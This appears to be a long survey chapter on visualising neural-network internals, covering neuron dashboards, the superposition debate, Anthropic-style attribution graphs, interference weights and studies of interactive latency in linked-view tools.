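The choice of scale matters most when a viewer compares passages. If the highest activation in a recipe is 4.2, its darkest word is shaded at 46 per cent when all the neuron's passages share one scale, but at 100 per cent when each passage has its own. With separate scales, a weak response looks as strong as the neuron's strongest response.

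Colour also shows where a neuron is active but not why. In a model such as GPT-2, the activation at "knee" depends on every word up to that point. The neuron might be responding to "knee", or to "goalkeeper" three words earlier. To find out, someone has to replace a word and see whether the activation changes.

A neuron may even be active because of a word that has not appeared yet, since a language model's task is to predict the next one. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated functions. A closer look showed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The tool's analysis of context had covered only the preceding text.

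Synthetic inputs have recently returned as text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons, then had new text written from the descriptions. This text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test of whether a description captures a neuron's strongest responses, but like the synthetic images, it shows little about moderate responses.

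### How a display led to a theory

*Feature Visualization* produced one of the field's most influential pictures by applying the method for making varied images to unit 55 in one of InceptionV1's later layers. The results showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and the article concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

*Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, also visualised the connections between neurons. A feature for cars in one layer appeared to spread into several neurons for dogs in the next. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it. This was the original example of superposition, the theory that later motivated SAEs.

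In an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread these examples. Nothing later in the network uses the supposed combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. Cammarata argues that the cat-and-car neuron was also mistaken for evidence of arbitrary packing. In the essay's account, faults in the architecture produced the mixtures by making the later layers overflow, and weak tools made them look more incoherent than they were.

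Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron first responds to one thing and comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Following the neuron through training shows how these responses are connected, but someone who saw only the finished neuron's examples might call it polysemantic.

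The strongest evidence in the essay is an experiment on InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same, Cammarata judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 were also broadly easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions were coarser, such as one that responded to many kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

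This seems to conflict with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that newer designs were no easier to interpret, but they tested different networks and sampled units from many layers. They also measured whether strangers could predict a unit's response, while the essay reports whether an expert found the unit legible. Running their two-choice test on the retrained InceptionV1, with some images that activate the unit only moderately, would be a good way to compare the claims.

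### The figures for language models

The essay contrasts recent results with two from 2023. Bricken and colleagues reported a median score of 0 out of 14 for neurons, and in an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. If the two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81 per cent of neurons, though the two jobs could differ.

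The estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job and how far down the range of activations one looks. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for his associates and MAGA hats, and the *Titanic* neuron does so for other voyages and steam engines. The estimates also change with whether the range is measured in percentiles or as a fraction of the maximum activation. Cammarata regards the single score as a rough guide and not a target to optimise.

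The contrast with 2023 is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show how much better tools contributed, because the models, criteria and units of counting also changed. The word "related" also leaves a lot to judgement. People readily find connections, as they did for random directions in BERT, so finding one is weak evidence by itself.

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, Cammarata's company, tried to make the case with less reliance on impressions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, or "experts". They grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons caused them and how the model used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

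They also used the written descriptions to predict activations. Given a neuron's description, another AI model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

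The 95 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 74 per cent that Paulo and colleagues reported for descriptions of SAE features, because the tests were different. Random text is an easy contrast, since even a description as vague as "sport" would usually separate football reports from it. A harder test would use passages about rugby, or passages that activate the neuron only moderately. Tigges and colleagues' own results were better for stronger activations.

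*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the findings depend on the texts in the sample. It proposes trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, which are cases where a safety researcher would most want an explanation to hold. inneratom-ai found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before sending them to the experts. Whether this also happens in Goodfire's model is unknown. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate.

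### Showing what a neuron writes

Passages and photographs show what activates a neuron, but not what it then does. In a transformer, an MLP neuron i adds aᵢwᵢ to the residual stream, where aᵢ is its activation and wᵢ is a vector that is fixed after training. The input therefore changes only the size and sign of the neuron's contribution.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each internal number. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the result to translate an internal vector into words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and present a version of the lens that discards much of that noise.

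One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made "John" more likely, as part of the program's name, John the Ripper, in the first and as the apostle's name in the second. An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John". The neuron makes the name more likely when its activation is negative, so a list of its highest activations would also leave out both prompts.

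In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This result concerns outputs, so it does not contradict the older finding that neurons are active on unrelated inputs. It also does not show that the model treats the two Johns as one concept, because a display that translates vectors into words may make two ideas look like one when they share a name.

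Websites already show how some features affect a model's output. For example, Neuronpedia's page for a Qwen3-1.7B feature labelled 'say "cleaning"' lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely, including "cleaning", "clean" and Chinese words with similar meanings, and those it makes less likely, such as "Pyramid". If the passages on a page have no obvious topic, such a list may reveal what they have in common.

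In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. This suggests that the descriptions capture something the model uses, even if they are incomplete.

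### Choosing between neurons and SAE features

Neurons are part of the model itself, so a tool can display them without training a second model. Their activations are also exact, whereas an SAE leaves part of the original activations unexplained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE features. SAEs had seemed necessary partly because researchers thought they needed fewer active units than neurons to describe a computation.

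Neurons exist only in the MLPs, and the residual stream has no natural coordinates. A tool that shows what the stream contains at a given point therefore needs another source of directions, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This would be a reason to use SAE features even if every neuron had a single meaning.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat MLP neurons differently from the residual stream. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

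Other researchers still consider neurons too mixed to read directly. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write that a neuron's activation contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. They add that even with perfect features, the connections between them would not be easy to read, because some large connections may be irrelevant to what the model does.

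A dashboard that shows only strong activations may also make neurons look easier to interpret than they are. Anthropic changed the activation function in MLP neurons to discourage superposition, which made the neurons easier to interpret but harmed performance. An extra normalisation step restored performance. According to a summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the researchers later suspected that this step let superposition back in through smaller activations, which such a dashboard would not show.

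*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron in an image model into purer features according to the circuits that activate it. For a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, a dashboard could then show the two in separate rows of examples, one for each circuit, under the same neuron.

The number of units may matter more to a viewer than whether each one has a clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. inneratom-ai estimates that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days to look through the examples for one token, so a readable display has to show only the few neurons that matter most for a particular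 answer.

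## Diagrams of a network's internal computation

A dashboard shows what one neuron or feature responds to, but a network's answer depends on interactions among many of them. A diagram of these interactions must define what each node stands for and what a line between two nodes means. It usually also borrows a metaphor, such as wiring or a route map. Each of these choices makes some conclusions easy to reach and hides others.

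### How people have drawn networks

*Critical Challenges for the Visual Representation of Deep Neural Networks* (Browne, Swift and Gardner, 2018) presents six case studies of how people picture these networks. Two of the pictures it cites, one from ecology and one from a chip company, have almost nothing in common.

In the ecologists' neural interpretation diagram, each neuron is a circle and each weight is a line. Larger weights have thicker lines, and a line's shade shows whether its weight is positive or negative. A connection's contribution is its weight multiplied by its input, so a thin line can contribute more than a thick one, although viewers will probably read thick lines as strong influences. For example, a weight of 5 on an input of 0.1 contributes 0.5, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of 10 contributes 5.

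In *What does machine learning look like?* (2017), the chip company Graphcore published a picture of AlexNet, the image classifier that won a major competition in 2012. BigDATAwire (2017) quotes the company as saying that the graph has 18.7 million vertices. Each vertex is a piece of computation that a compiler schedules on Graphcore's chips, rather than a neuron. The graph also includes the backward pass, which adjusts the weights during training and isn't used when the finished network classifies a photograph. The graph is a plan of operations that would look the same for any photograph, whereas a brain scan records activity. A gallery in Wired nevertheless called Graphcore's pictures "brain scans".

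Neural networks are often compared to brains. In the thesis *Neurological Metaphor in Deep Learning*, Browne argues that this comparison overstates the likeness, hides other ways of understanding the technology and confuses public debate. Browne proposes divination, surveillance and memory as alternative metaphors.

Researchers mostly use architecture diagrams, with boxes for layers and arrows for the data passing between them. Noema's *Blueprints Of Intelligence* compares these to blueprints that experts can read. But blueprints depend on shared conventions, and the twelve AI experts interviewed for *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems* (Marshall, Freitas and Jay, 2020) interpreted such diagrams in different ways.

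### Four metaphors for a transformer

| Metaphor | A node is | A line is | What the picture asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered wiring | A neuron | A weight | Signals pass from each layer to the next along fixed connections |
| Shared channel | A layer or attention head | Reading from or writing to the residual stream | Any part can use what any earlier part has added |
| Circuit | A neuron, feature or head | The effect of one part on another | A few parts perform a task, and the rest can be left out |
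| Route through a prompt | The residual stream at one token and one depth | An operation that brought information there | These operations mattered most for this prediction |

Wiring diagrams suit small networks with older architectures. Drawing the connections from the residual stream to the neurons of just one layer of GPT-2 small would take 2.4 million lines. In a transformer, layer 3 can also affect layer 9 directly through the residual stream, but a wiring diagram shows it acting only through the layers between them.

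Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a shared communication channel. This corrects the impression that a layer can read only the previous layer's output, because layer 9 can directly read what layer 3 added. But the word "channel" may suggest separate messages with addresses, whereas a later layer picks up anything in the stream that points partly in the direction it reads, whether or not that is useful.

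Each part of a neural network usually affects a great many others, at least slightly, so a researcher drawing a diagram of the network's computation has to decide which effects are small enough to leave out. The diagram can therefore make the computation look more self-contained than it is. An electronic circuit differs in that an engineer designed its parts for a purpose, and current flows only where there is a conductor.

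A route diagram covers only one prompt. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan et al., 2024) presents an interactive version built at Meta. Each token has a column with two nodes per layer, which represent the residual stream after the attention heads and after the MLP. The tool works backwards from the prediction and at each step keeps only the operations whose contribution exceeds a threshold. If "Dallas" supplies 8 per cent of a node through attention and "the" supplies 1 per cent, a threshold of 4 per cent keeps the line from "Dallas" and removes the line from "the".

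The user can then click on a line to see which attention head was most responsible for it, or on an MLP to see which neurons contributed most to the prediction. These may not be the most active neurons, because a very active neuron may have little effect on the prediction. Clicking on a node lists the words the model would predict if it stopped there, using a technique called the logit lens.

Tufanov and colleagues say their method is about 100 times faster than typical patching methods, which run the model again for every part they alter. Their tool estimates all the contributions from one run, and they tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. But the tool doesn't check whether removing a part would change the prediction. Its threshold can also hide small contributions that add up to a large share. For example, fifty contributions of 1 per cent each make up half of a node, but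 a threshold of 4 per cent hides them all.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph also covers a single prompt, but its nodes are mainly features, so a viewer can see what kind of information passes along a line. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic from earlier work with transcoders. It has six steps:

1. They train a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. The features at layer l have activations aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ), where xₗ is the residual stream, Eₗ is a table of weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones, so the imitation of the MLP at layer l is

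   ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

   where Dₖₗ is the table of weights from the features at layer k to the output at layer l.
2. For one prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns and treat them as fixed. Wherever the imitation differs from the real MLP output, they add an error node that makes up the difference. The combined model then gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
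3. They compute the direct effect of every node s on every later node t:

   Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is how much the input to t rises for each unit of that activation. If a feature receives 2.0 and −0.6 from two other features and 0.3 from an error node, its total input is 1.7.
4. They prune the graph to its most influential nodes and lines. To measure a node's influence on the output, they take the absolute values of the effects, scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths from the node to the output. If the output gets 10 per cent of its input from Y and 60 per cent from X, and X gets half of its input from Y, then Y's influence is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.
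5. They group features with similar roles by hand into supernodes.
6. They change a supernode's activations in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The grouping in step 5 depends on the prompt. When the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts, but here only its first letter mattered, so the researchers merged them. The researchers tried several ways of clustering features automatically, but none produced all the groups they needed.

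Pruning is essential because even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth and reduce the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent. A completeness score measures this share, and it falls when influential nodes get more of their input from errors or pruned nodes. For another acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, a milder setting left 236 nodes and 0.87, and a harsher one left 27 nodes and 0.58. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines.

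The graph describes an imperfect imitation of the network. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In an 18-layer research model, replacing all the MLPs without correcting the errors left the most likely next token unchanged on about half of a set of prompts that the original model had answered correctly but without great confidence.

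Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested how well the graphs predict interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the earlier feature off. When they made the same change in the original model and in the version with fixed attention patterns and error nodes, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew from layer to layer, so a short path in an attribution graph is better supported than a long one.

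### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), contains the best-known example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state and then the capital, or memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

The graph contains both a two-step path from Dallas to Austin and a shortcut that doesn't pass through Texas. In the two-step path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. Texas and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin".

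The team then inhibited each group, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When the team inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

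The team tested the middle step more directly by swapping features. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt activated features for California. When the team inhibited the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not American states, though some needed stronger changes.

Memorisation alone would not explain this result, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The swap is also better evidence than some of the effects on other features. The intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

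Attribution graphs place each node above the token where it is active, and in another example this layout helped show that the model had planned a rhyme in advance. When the model wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features affected the last word only when the change was made at the line break. A list of important features without their positions would not have revealed the planning. The team found such features in about half the poems it examined.

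Some graphs have parallel paths rather than a single chain of steps. The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the tens digit. Inhibiting the features for the 9 should then give 92, but the model answered 91, so the test supported the graph's general structure but not the exact arithmetic.

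Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### What the graphs leave out

Because step 2 takes the attention patterns as given, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows lines from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because the name had followed "Aunt" before.

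The gap is worse for multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. The added information makes the graphs more complete but not simpler, because attention depends on pairs of features. With 235 active features at each of two tokens, there are up to about 55,000 pairs.

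Error nodes have no incoming lines, so tracing a path back to one ends there. In one test, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably imitates the model less well on unusual prompts like this one, which safety researchers often study, than on ordinary text.

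The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which known names suppress. Explaining why the model invents an answer about a person requires finding out why those features were inactive. Researchers found the features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the made-up "Michael Batkin".

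Finally, a graph can be easy to read because the transcoder has simplified the computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1, and its average path was 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But in the longer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits part of its computation.

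### Making the graphs easier to read

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of open models, and a website hosted by Neuronpedia for exploring them. With these tools, the slowest step was grouping similar nodes, which took a researcher one to two hours per graph. Later work has concentrated on automating this step, using different criteria for similarity.

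*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes rules for naming features based on where they are most active across a set of related prompts. A feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" is named "Texas", and one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The method then suppresses the features for one entity and amplifies those for another, as in the swap of Texas for California. As a control, it makes changes of equal total influence to the most influential features, whatever their names, because changing any set of influential features is likely to alter the output.

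*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by their place in the computation. It calculates how much of each neuron's activation comes from each word of the prompt and how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely answer. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both measures. Their overall similarity is the harmonic mean, 2uv / (u + v), where u and v are the similarities on each measure and negative values count as zero. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions.

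They also found that a node's meaning can't always be read from its position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, so a node above "is" may depend on words much further back.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method in which a language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature and then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

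Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had grouped by hand. They also gave a language model the description of a supernode and asked which of ten features belonged to it. The model was right 67 per cent of the time for the human groups and 81 per cent for automatic groups of similar size, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. However, groups whose members have similar descriptions score higher on this test, and people may have grouped features that look different but do the same job on the graph's prompt.

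They also tried 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about American states and half about countries. The method found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. In two others it missed features for that step, and in one the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. These prompts are a fairly easy case, because researchers already knew what the middle step should be. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues also point out that their method ignores each feature's position and all the lines between features. A supernode could therefore combine features with opposite effects.

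The method yields far fewer useful results when the structure is unknown. Researchers ran it on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most interesting graphs, and found two worth presenting. One was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model under study completed with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

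Researchers can also make the network itself sparser. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and others, who trained transformers whose weights were mostly zero and found that this made the circuits easier to interpret but the models less capable. Drori repeated the experiment and found that some of the small, readable circuits did not faithfully represent what the model computed.

### Why a diagram of the weights can mislead

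An attribution graph explains a model's answer to one prompt, so each new prompt needs a new graph. A diagram of the weights would cover every prompt at once, but Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid a problem with the weights.

Diagrams of a network's connections can show misleading links because features share the residual stream. If one feature writes to the stream in the direction d and a later one reads in the direction e, the connection between them is d · e, which researchers call a virtual weight. Suppose a recipe feature writes along (1, 0) and a football feature reads along (0.6, 0.8). Their virtual weight is 0.6, so a diagram would join them with a thick line even if no text ever activates both. Researchers call connections that do nothing useful, or do harm, interference weights. They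 are hard to avoid when a model has many more features than dimensions.

Ameisen and colleagues found that in their 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming a game led to features with no obvious connection to games. The strongest connections made much more sense when the researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features were active together. But this correction hides any connection in which one feature always prevents the other from activating, because the two are never active together and the weight becomes zero.

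Turner and colleagues measured the problem in a transformer small enough to examine thoroughly. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP, then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters.

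They judged each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without it:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, Varₚ is the variance when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability, and E is the average over the text. A weight that adds 2 to the score of a single token with a probability of 0.5 gets ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5. The same addition for a token with a probability of 0.0001 gets about 0.0002. The other measure, helpfulness, is how much removing the weight raises the model's prediction error on average, so it is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse.

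Turner and colleagues' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the titles of some scientific papers. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect makes the predictions worse. When they sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and "utions" dropped far down the list. This example doesn't depend on the transcoder, since both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

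Thick lines in a diagram can suggest the wrong mechanism, as they do for a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code. The attention heads signal that the text is code, and strong inhibition from other kinds of white space keeps the feature inactive on spaces and tabs. This inhibition matters most, and the weight from the line-break token itself is small. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which makes the feature look as if it counts tokens, but position also affects the feature through the attention heads, and the two effects nearly cancel.

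Large weights are sometimes helpful. For example, the largest weights of a feature that is active on Chinese text connected it to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. But nobody can tell from the size of a weight whether it is helpful or misleading.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the prediction error by about 0.01 nats, which means that the probability of the correct token fell by about 1 per cent on average. Removing 85 per cent raised the error by 0.07 nats, a fall in probability of about 7 per cent. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage. The most effective weights were helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

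Even so, filtering did not produce a readable diagram. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these averages were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 per cent of the weights would account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million connections in a single-layer model, which would nearly fill a 4K screen at one pixel each. They suspect that a better choice of units would help more than a better filter, because the same model might need far fewer connections if its nodes were, for example, parts of speech instead of single tokens. They also say that their measures would be hard to apply to the largest models.

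## Interactive exploration with several linked views

An interactive tool can show a small part of a network's connections and let the user decide what to look at next, instead of drawing them all at once.

### Seven kinds of interaction

*Toward a Deeper Understanding of the Role of Interaction in Information Visualization* (Yi, Kang and colleagues, 2007) surveys 59 papers and 51 systems and collects 311 interaction techniques. These were hard to sort by mechanism because different displays need different mechanisms for the same job. To compare two variables in a scatter plot, for instance, a user assigns them to the axes, while in a table the user puts the two columns side by side and sorts one of them. The paper therefore groups the techniques by what the user wants to achieve.

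| Type | What the user wants | Example for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Select | To mark an item and keep track of it | Mark a misclassified sentence before rearranging a plot |
| Explore | To see other items | Move to another region of a feature map |
| Reconfigure | To see a different arrangement | Sort neurons by activation instead of by number |
| Encode | To see a different representation | Replace a heatmap with a histogram |
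| Abstract/Elaborate | To see less or more detail | Zoom in on a cluster, then open one feature's examples |
| Filter | To see only items that meet a condition | Hide the features that are inactive on a prompt |
| Connect | To see related items | Click on a feature to highlight the words that activate it |

Some techniques belong to more than one type. Yi and colleagues did not include comparison as a type because it is a broader goal that a user may pursue by filtering, rearranging or recolouring the data.

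All seven types change what the user sees but usually leave the data unchanged. Someone studying a neural network can also edit the prompt or an activation and run the model again, which produces new data and lets them test an idea as well as look for one.

Linked views are several displays of the same data in which a selection in one changes the others. They depend on the "connect" type of interaction. A selection amounts to a list of rows in the activation table, and each display highlights those rows in its own way. Visualisation researchers call this brushing.

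Linked views let an engineer use what one view shows to choose which sentences to examine in the next. Suppose a classifier mislabels 200 out of 10,000 sentences. The engineer selects the 200 in a table, and a projection shows that 60 of them lie close together. The engineer selects those 60, and a matrix of activations shows that one neuron is active on 55 of them but on only 300 of the 10,000 sentences. The engineer reads those 55 and finds that most contain a double negative.

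This process can also produce false leads. If the projection uses the same activations as the matrix, some neurons are bound to differ between the selected group and the rest, because the projection separated the two by those differences. Even with a randomly chosen group, about 31 of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small layer would pass a test with a 1 per cent false positive rate. The engineer should therefore check the neuron on new sentences.

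### Half a second of delay

Liu and Heer, in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (2014), tested whether a tool's speed affects what people find with it. They asked 16 people with data analysis experience to explore two data sets for up to 30 minutes each. One contained 4.5 million check-ins on a location-sharing service and the other 140 million records of US flights. The tool showed each data set in four or five linked views.

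Liu and Heer had the tool add half a second to every query for one of the two data sets. Brushing took 520 milliseconds instead of 20, and zooming took 1,500 instead of 1,000. Half of the participants had the delay in their first session and half in their second. Participants described their thoughts aloud, and Liu and Heer counted the observations, generalisations and hypotheses in the recordings.

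With the delay, people brushed less, looked at less of the data, and made observations, generalisations and hypotheses at lower rates. The delay had no significant effect on statements based on a single view, so the loss was mainly in statements that combined several views, which depend on brushing. People who had experienced the delay in their first session also made fewer observations and generalisations in the second, after the delay was removed.

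Six of the 16 participants noticed no difference in speed, and 15 thought that the half-second delay had not influenced them. Asking users is therefore a poor way to judge whether a tool is fast enough. The delay affected zooming less than brushing, possibly because it made zooming take only 50 per cent longer but brushing 26 times as long.

The participants didn't have to check their findings, so the experiment measured how many ideas they voiced, not how many were correct. Slower tools can encourage thought. Liu and Heer cite an experiment with a sliding-tile puzzle in which people who had to type a command for each move, instead of pressing a key, planned more and needed fewer moves.

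The effect of a delay also depends on the task. Battle, Crouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior*, had people search for a dinosaur in a grid of 400 pictures, nearly all of birds. Only about 1 per cent of the grid was visible at a time. Delays significantly affected how people searched only when hints had made the task easier, and the effect grew gradually instead of starting at a threshold. They also describe a follow-up to Liu and Heer's experiment that found no consistent difference between delays of 6 and 12 seconds. This suggests that, in an interpretability tool, instant highlighting matters more than making a long computation a second shorter.

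### Precomputed results or a live model

To respond within 20 milliseconds, a tool usually has to do most of its computation in advance. This is easy for a fixed data set but harder for a large language model, because users may want to try prompts that nobody has run before.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how teaching tools deal with the difficulty of running large models interactively. Transformer Explainer accepts any prompt, but it runs GPT-2, a small model, in the user's browser. AnimatedLLM replays stored results from much larger models, but users can't run anything themselves. The team's own tool, also called PatchLens, runs large models on remote computers. Its users can write their own prompts for models of the size that researchers study, but they depend on an outside service.

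Some results are also too numerous to store. Even GPT-2 small produces millions of attention weights for a single long passage, and a full explanation of each weight would need its own table.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an Anthropic tool of the same name for investigating attention heads. The tool combines stored results with a live model. According to the documentation for its public code (Anthropic, *headvis*), the interface works entirely from stored files, while an optional server handles new prompts and explains individual links between tokens. The server saves each explanation for immediate reuse. To keep the files small, the stored attention patterns contain only the larger shares of attention. The stored passages come from each tenth of a head's activation range, so users can look beyond the top examples.

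Users of the public code have to complete the parts that run a model. Anthropic suggests having Claude write them from the specification.

### How HeadVis explains attention

Attention heads are harder to display than neurons because they link pairs of positions. A head also has two separate functions, choosing where to attend and copying information from there.

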